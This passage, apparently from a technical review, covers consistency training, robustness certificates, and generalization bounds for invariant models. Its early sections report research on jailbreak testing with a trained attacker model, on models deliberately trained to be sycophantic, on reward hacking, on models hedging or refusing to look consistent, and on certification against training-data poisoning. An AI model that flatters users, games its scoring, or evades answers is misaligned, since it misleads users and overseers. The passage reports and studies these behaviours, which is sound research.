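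Han's group also tested jailbreak resistance by training a separate model to attack each defended model. This is a stronger test than a fixed list of wrappers, which matters because adversarial logit pairing had looked robust until it faced stronger attacks. Their method blocked nearly 99% of attacks. The comparison with BCT is unclear, because the abstract reports that BCT blocked 87% of attacks, while the introduction reports that 87% succeeded. The attacker had a fixed training budget, so a stronger one might succeed more often.

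### When the plain answer is bad

Irpan and colleagues state that their method's main limitation is its assumption that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. If the model doesn't, the method can make it consistently unsafe. They filtered the jailbreak data to prevent this. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails. They trained open models to misbehave in controlled ways and then applied consistency training. One group had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, including wrong ones.

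ACT raised the sycophancy rate of these models by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but its runs varied too much to rule out chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the 2025 results to their models' starting point, since the models' responses to plain prompts were often already sycophantic. The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, by 55.2 points for ACT and 48.5 for BCT. Consistency training can therefore strengthen or weaken a fault, so developers need to measure its effect. These faults were artificial, and the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero in models that already had standard instruction training.

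A model can also become consistent by hedging or refusing to answer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that rewarding only an equal tone on opposite political requests pushed a model towards this behaviour. Its training method adds a second reward for helpfulness to prevent this, much as a label loss rules out the constant classifier.

### Suggestions that are correct

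A model should ignore a user's suggestion only if the suggestion carries no information. Suppose a model can only guess on some four-option questions, and users' suggestions on them are right 60% of the time. Following the suggestions gives 60% accuracy, compared with 25% for ignoring them. The correct answer then depends on which version of the prompt the model receives, so the premise of the no-trade-off theorem fails and invariance reduces accuracy.

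Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured this drawback on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained both models with four methods: BCT, ACT, a version that matches attention, and one that uses reinforcement learning to make the models choose the suggested option equally often with and without the suggestion. On questions the models got wrong without a suggestion, the models followed both correct and wrong suggestions more than half the time before training and far less often afterwards. Depending on the method, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. Earlier tests of these methods used only wrong suggestions, so they could not detect the drop for correct ones.

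The improvement also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. During training, it came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention version removed less than a tenth of the wrong answers it caused, and BCT made Llama slightly worse than before training. Using suggestions in four positions during BCT extended its effect to the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the effect at the beginning.

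After training with the reinforcement-learning method, Gemma behaved somewhat like the constant classifier. It answered "D" to 54% of plain questions, so it seemed to resist any suggestion of another letter. A stricter count lowered the share of errors the method appeared to fix to 18% for suggestions placed just after the options. These experiments covered two small models that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently. Gupta and colleagues point to a possible remedy from Wang and others, who made suggestions correct half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right. This requires known answers, which consistency training was meant to avoid.

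### Certificates for present language models

Consistency training supplies no certificate. Recent papers do give certificates for current language models, but only for narrow kinds of change. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models that classify texts. For each text it computes a number $d$ such that replacing up to $d$ words leaves the label unchanged. The definition compares texts position by position, so it does not cover an inserted sentence or a free paraphrase. It also places no condition on the meaning of the new words, so a certificate with $d = 1$ for "The film was good" would cover "The film was bad", even though the label should change.

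*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance on randomly perturbed prompts up to a stated failure ratio, 10% in its main check. This guarantee is probabilistic, so it offers little protection against someone who can try many prompts. The method also requires the unperturbed prompt, which a deployed system may never receive. On some tasks it certified unmodified models only to a limited extent, but additionally correcting the models substantially raised the share of certified examples.

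*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a certificate based on how many paraphrases from a declared list lead a classifier to the same decision. The certificate does not cover paraphrases outside the list, just as a check on a grid of angles does not cover untested angles.

Certificates for free text generation have addressed tampering with a model's training data rather than reworded prompts. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) bounds the effect of such tampering. Its certified robustness rises later in a response, partly because well-trained models fall back on standard refusals, which are stable whether or not a refusal is the right answer.

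## From training data to unseen inputs

An invariance penalty and a verified loss are both averages over a finite set of training pictures, so even a sound certificate for every one of them doesn't guarantee anything about a new picture. For example, a program could store CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures with every rotation of each by up to 10 degrees, return the stored label for these, and return "dog" for everything else. Its answer is correct for every training picture and stays the same under these rotations, so all 50,000 certificates are valid and the invariance penalty is zero. But it gets only about 10% of new pictures right, because almost none of them match a stored picture and it labels the rest "dog".

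Trained networks do much better than this program because they give similar outputs for similar pictures. A verifier cannot determine how much better, since that is a statistical question. Researchers can either bound the difference in performance between training and new data in advance, using properties of the data and the model, or measure it on pictures not used in training.

### How much data robustness takes

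The best-known theoretical result is by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They study an artificial problem with two classes whose typical pictures are negatives of each other. Heavy random noise hides the typical picture in any single example, and the learner has to estimate it from labelled examples.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, every pixel averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner uses one training example as its estimate of that class's average and assigns a new picture to the class it resembles more. The noise averages out over so many pixels that this learner is typically wrong on only about 0.004% of new pictures. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.25, the error rises to about 50%, because the estimate is also noisy and the attacker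 can exploit the noise in every pixel at once. With four training examples, the error under attack falls to about 0.03%.

The gap widens as images get larger. With 100 million pixels and noise of 50, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but this learner needs more than 100 to withstand the attack. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this gap. In their model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of pixels, up to a logarithmic factor, while one example is always enough for ordinary accuracy.

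The theorem shows that good ordinary accuracy on new data is not evidence of robust accuracy on new data, even when more examples would make both easy to achieve. It assumes normally distributed noise and an attacker who controls every pixel separately. It doesn't give the number of photographs needed for CIFAR-10, and its proof doesn't apply to rotation, where the attacker controls a single angle.

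*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) studies how many examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability, whatever the distribution of the data. Results of this kind are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The paper assumes that the transformations form a group and never change an input's label. Its results depend on whether some model in the learner's class also fits the transformed inputs.

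If some model in the class fits both the original and the transformed inputs, data augmentation helps, though it does not make the best possible use of the data. If some model fits the original inputs but none also fits the transformed ones, augmentation can hurt. Suppose one classifier labels all upright photographs correctly but fails on upside-down ones, and another is mediocre on both. Training on all rotations may favour the mediocre one, even if no upside-down photograph occurs in use. Shao and colleagues prove that an optimal learner in this case has to distinguish original inputs from transformed ones, which ordinary augmentation does not do.

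Their sample sizes depend on two new measures of how complex a class of models is relative to the transformations. These measures characterise what is learnable in principle, but they are hard to compute for a deep network, so a developer cannot use them to calculate how many pictures to collect.

Zhu, An and Huang, in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, try to make such a measure computable. They count how many training pictures one has to keep so that transformations of the kept pictures reproduce all the others. If rotations of 100 pictures generated a whole dataset of 50,000, an invariant model would in effect have only 100 pictures to fit, and it would have little room to memorise. They bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training pictures.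 For invariant models with outputs between $-B$ and $B$, the bound is

$$24B\sqrt{\frac{N}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training pictures and $N$ the number that must be kept.

The Rademacher complexity of such models can never exceed $B$, so the formula adds information only if $N$ is below $n/576$, which means fewer than 87 for 50,000 pictures. But no CIFAR-10 picture is a rotated version of another, so $N$ equals $n$, and Zhu and colleagues state that the condition is too strict for rotations of these photographs. They relax it by assuming a Lipschitz constant for the model, which lets a kept picture stand in for others that are only close to one of its rotations. They leave the analysis of particular kinds of network to future work.

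The number of kept pictures is more useful for comparing transformations. In experiments on four datasets, transformations that required fewer kept pictures also led to smaller gaps between training and test error. Changes of viewpoint did best on a dataset of three-dimensional objects, and cropping did best on the other three.

### A bound for finitely many sampled transformations

Most training programs try only a finite number of transformations per picture. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) analyses this case for data augmentation. A learner applies the same $n$ randomly drawn transformations to each of $m$ pictures and minimises the average loss on the results. The paper bounds the expected difference between the loss on new, untransformed pictures and the training loss.

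Let $P$ be the distribution of natural pictures and $P_T$ their distribution after a random transformation. Write $S$ for the training pictures, $E$ for the $n$ transformations and $W$ for the trained weights. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ measures how much the weights reveal about the training pictures, and $I_i(E;W)$ how much they reveal about the transformations once picture $i$ is known. Then

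$$|\text{gap}| \;\le\; R\left(\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_T)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W)}{m}} + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{2\,I_i(E;W)}{n}}\right).$$

The theorem assumes that extreme losses are rare, a condition that any bounded loss meets with $R$ equal to half its range. The main analysis also assumes that the transformations form a group, although Bouyahia and colleagues say that the results extend to other sets of transformations.

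The first of the three terms, the KL divergence, is large if the network is trained on pictures that would never occur naturally, and more data does not reduce it. The second term shrinks with more pictures and the third with more transformations. A wider range of transformations can therefore make the weights depend less on individual pictures, but it also moves the training data further from the natural pictures.

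Suppose a developer picks one of 20 finished networks by its error rate on 50,000 pictures, each transformed in the same ten random ways. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so $R = 0.5$. The choice among 20 networks carries at most $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ units of information about anything. The second term is therefore at most 0.5 percentage points and the third at most 39 points. With 1,000 transformations per picture, the third would be at most 3.9 points.

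Bouyahia and colleagues give a similar formula for finite cases, but they replace the information in the third term with the logarithm of the number of possible transformations, which is the most information one random draw can contain. Ten independent draws can contain ten times as much, so the third term in their formula is too small unless the number of candidate networks limits the information.

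The first term depends on the data. If the transformations are the four quarter-turns and natural pictures occur equally often in all four positions, the term is zero. If all natural pictures are upright, the KL divergence is $\ln 4$ and the term alone is 83 percentage points. For a network trained from scratch, counting possible weights gives a useless bound. Even for a small network with 230,000 weights of 32 bits each, the second term is about 7, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

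Bouyahia and colleagues also estimated the terms of a refined version of the bound for small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The estimated bound rose with the strength of the transformations and tracked the measured gap, mostly because of the KL term. But they estimated all three terms with additional neural networks, and their method for mutual information tends to underestimate it, so the plotted curve is not a guarantee. The bound also concerns the average loss on natural pictures, not the worst loss over a transformation set, so it would not limit robust error even if it were tight.

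### Robust overfitting

Experiments confirm that the gap can be large. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) studied adversarial training against pixel noise on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Ordinary networks often keep improving on test images long after they fit the training images almost perfectly. Under adversarial training, however, the robust error on test images reached its lowest point partway through and then rose, while the robust error on training images kept falling. During that later phase, a developer watching only the training loss would wrongly think that the network was becoming more robust.

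Rice and colleagues report that stopping training at the best point recovered the lost robustness. Early stopping matched the gains of virtually all then-recent improvements to adversarial training, and other remedies for overfitting, such as ordinary regularisation, added little to it. Their results concern pixel perturbations, so the effect may be weaker for rotations and other transformations with few parameters. The results are still a reason to measure robust accuracy on held-out images throughout training.

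### Invariance on unfamiliar pictures

The gap can widen further when new inputs come from a different distribution. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested this in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), using small networks on handwritten digits without the 9s. The transformations were quarter-turns in one experiment and three cyclic shifts in the other. They compared data augmentation, augmentation with a penalty on the squared change in the scores, and weight-tying, which builds the invariance into the architecture. Each figure is the mean of four runs, and "score change" measures how much the outputs vary, as a squared distance.

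| Method | Accuracy, quarter-turns | Score change | Accuracy, shifts | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-tying | 94.6% | 0.00 | 96.6% | 0.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 96.2% | 50.8 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 93.1% | 0.01 |

The augmented networks classified digits almost as accurately as the weight-tied ones, although their scores changed a great deal under the transformations. They had learned only to put each version of a digit on the right side of the decision boundary. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually replaced the digits with clothing images from FashionMNIST, the augmented networks' predictions began to vary under rotation and shifts after even a slight change in the data. The predictions of the penalised and weight-tied networks stayed nearly invariant even after a large change.

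This is evidence in favour of penalties, but the networks lost 6.1 points of accuracy for rotations and 3.1 for shifts. The researchers raised the penalty weight until the networks relied on nearly the same parts of a picture at every orientation, which is a much stricter aim than the grid accuracy that Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tuned for. The penalised networks also became less sensitive to changes of any kind, which could explain both the stable answers and the lost accuracy. Moskalev and colleagues prove that, for a linear network, minimising the penalty cannot increase the largest factor by which the network stretches a change in its input. They do not prove that the factor falls, so the evidence for a general loss of sensitivity is experimental.

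A network can also give stable but wrong answers on unfamiliar pictures. As the pictures changed, the penalised network kept more of its accuracy than the augmented one for shifts, but not for rotations. The experiments used fully connected networks with 230,000 weights, so it is unclear how far the result extends to modern architectures.

A certificate is a proof about one input and one network, so it stays valid wherever the input came from. But a change in the source of the inputs affects how many of them get a certificate and how many of the certified answers are right. A certified accuracy of 63.2% on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't reliably predict certified accuracy on photographs from another camera.

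### What a held-out test set guarantees

The most practical guarantee about new inputs comes from counting successes on pictures that played no part in training. Each test picture either is classified correctly with a certificate or is not. If the pictures are a random sample from the inputs of interest, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the share $p$ in the whole population is

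$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured share and $n$ the number of pictures.

Yang, Laurel and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand small changes in scale, rotation, contrast and brightness together. They certified 49% of the 100 test pictures used in DeepG's tests and 42.3% of all 10,000 test pictures.

| Test pictures | Certified accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
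|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 39% to 59% |
| 10,000 | 42.3% | 41.3% to 43.3% |

The two results are compatible, since the larger sample's figure lies well inside the smaller one's interval. But a reader who saw only the 49% might overestimate the certified share by almost seven points. DeepG had certified 43% of the same 100 pictures for an adversarially trained network, with an interval from 33% to 53%. The group describes its results on the subset as equal or better, but 100 pictures are too few to show which network would do better on new ones.

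Unlike grid accuracy, certified accuracy with a sound verifier cannot exceed true robust accuracy. The lower end of the interval therefore means that, with about 97.5% confidence, at least 41.3% of all pictures from the same source are classified correctly under every allowed combination of the four changes. The certificates cover all the allowed transformations of each test picture, and random sampling lets us extend the result from the test pictures to the population.

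This guarantee is about a share of inputs and doesn't identify which ones will fail. It also can't rule out rare failures. If all 10,000 pictures had certificates, up to 0.03% of the population could still lack one, at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for random angles that all pass. A system that handles a million inputs a day could then receive 300 uncertified ones daily.

Random sampling is the assumption most likely to fail. The first interval holds only if the 100 pictures are a random subset, and both intervals are useful only if the CIFAR-10 test set resembles the pictures the network will be used on. No formula applied to the test results can show whether it does. The pictures must also be independent of one another. Ten thousand frames from ten car journeys contain far less information than 10,000 unrelated photographs, because the network usually classifies neighbouring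 frames all correctly or all incorrectly.

### Choosing settings on the test pictures

The interval also assumes that the developer did not use the test pictures to choose the network. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml used them to choose the penalty weight. If a developer tries 20 weights, some networks will score well partly by luck, and picking the highest score favours those networks.

Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any true accuracy, limits the size of this effect. For one network fixed in advance, the chance that the measured share differs from the true share by at least $t$ is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. To cover $K$ networks at once, divide the allowed error probability of 5% among them, which gives the margin

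$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test pictures, the margin is 1.36 points for one network and 1.83 points for the best of 20. The table gives margins for other cases, including the 300 combinations of settings that Kaulen and colleagues tried for each method.

| Networks compared | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 points | 4.3 points | 1.36 points |
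| 20 | 18.3 points | 5.8 points | 1.83 points |
| 300 | 21.7 points | 6.9 points | 2.17 points |

The margin grows slowly with the number of networks and quickly as the test set shrinks. It is an upper limit on the error, and the typical error is smaller. If 20 networks all had a true grid accuracy of 77% and their measured values varied independently, the best one would score about 0.8 points too high on average. In practice, the networks are tested on the same pictures and tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the effect further.

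In the main 2019 result, the KL penalty raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by 6.3 points over adversarial training alone, far more than selection could explain. But selection could account for some of the smaller differences, such as the 0.13 points between applying the label loss to original and to transformed pictures. It could also affect rankings of certified training methods that differ by half a point.

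The calculation holds only if the developer fixes the list of settings before looking at any test results. Often a developer sees that a weight of 2 works better than 1, tries 3, changes the learning rate because of the result, and keeps adjusting. The number of settings that could have been tried is then much larger than the number that were, and the margin calculated for 20 settings may be too narrow. Researchers who reuse a public benchmark for years face the same problem as a group.

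A separate validation set solves it:

1. Set aside part of the training data, for example 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.
2. Train every candidate on the other 45,000 and compare them on the 5,000, as often as necessary.
3. Choose one setting and, if desired, retrain with it on all 50,000 pictures.
4. Measure the final network once on the test set.

The margin for the final measurement is again 1.36 points, regardless of how many candidates the developer compared. Because the validation set is small, the developer may choose a slightly worse network, but the reported figure is still valid for the chosen network. Early stopping needs the same treatment, because picking the best point in training is also a selection among networks. This procedure leaves less data for training, at least until the last step, and requires computing robust or certified accuracy on the validation pictures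 for every candidate. For slow verifiers, this computation may be the larger obstacle.

### Verifying each input at the time of use

A developer can avoid generalising from old inputs to new ones by running the verifier on each new input as it arrives. The true label is unknown, so the verifier checks the label the network predicted. A certificate for that label holds for an input from any source, so it requires no assumption about random sampling, but it does not show that the prediction is correct.

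Published certified accuracies do not show how often a certified prediction is correct, because they leave out pictures for which a verifier could certify a wrong label. The CIFAR-10 network that Yang, Laurel and colleagues trained for 10-degree rotations labels 80.5% of test pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 63.2%. The share of its certified predictions that are correct could be anywhere from 76% (63.2 out of 82.7), if all of the 19.5% of pictures it mislabels had a certificate for the wrong label, to 100%, if none did. A developer can find the true figure by verifying the predicted labels on a test set and counting how many of the certified ones are correct.

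A certificate limits the harm a transformation can do. Suppose a user's photograph is a natural photograph rotated by at most 10 degrees, and the verifier certifies the prediction for rotations of up to 10 degrees around it. Apart from interpolation effects, the certified range includes the natural photograph, so the network gives both the same label. A certified prediction can then be wrong only if the network also mislabels the natural photograph. This network mislabels 19.5% of natural photographs, so rotations within the range cannot raise the share of inputs with a certified wrong answer above 19.5%.

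The argument requires the certified range to be centred on the photograph as received. If the photograph is already rotated by 8 degrees, the range runs from −2 to 18 degrees from upright. The network's training covered only 10 degrees either way, so it will probably be certified on a smaller share of rotated photographs than of the mostly upright test set. Training on a range twice as wide would help, but wider ranges are harder to certify.

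The developer also needs a plan for inputs without a certificate, such as asking a person or taking a second photograph. On the upright test set, between 17.3% and 36.8% of pictures would lack a certificate, depending on how many wrong predictions have one. Rejecting all of these pictures would discard many correct predictions that the verifier failed to certify.

Certification is also slow. On a data-centre graphics card, Yang, Laurel and colleagues needed between 0.26 and 2.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, depending on the transformations. For the 10-degree rotations they used 100,000 splits, each needing about as much computing as two network runs, so one certified prediction takes about as much as 200,000 ordinary ones. These times are for batches of 10,000 pictures, which share the calculation of the interpolation weights. A picture that arrives alone would take longer unless the program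 stores the weights for all splits in advance.

Verifying the steering network took 0.11 seconds per picture for rotations of up to 2 degrees, again in large batches. A camera that delivers 30 pictures a second leaves 0.033 seconds for each, so one such card could check fewer than a third of them in real time. The car could still use the available results by slowing down when the certified range of steering angles is wide. But a narrow range would not show that the steering is correct, because the range could be around the wrong angle.

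Other verifiers fit less well. Branch and bound is too slow for decisions that cannot wait. Randomised smoothing needs fewer runs of the network than the interval method for 10-degree rotations, but it needs them for every prediction, even when no certificate is needed.
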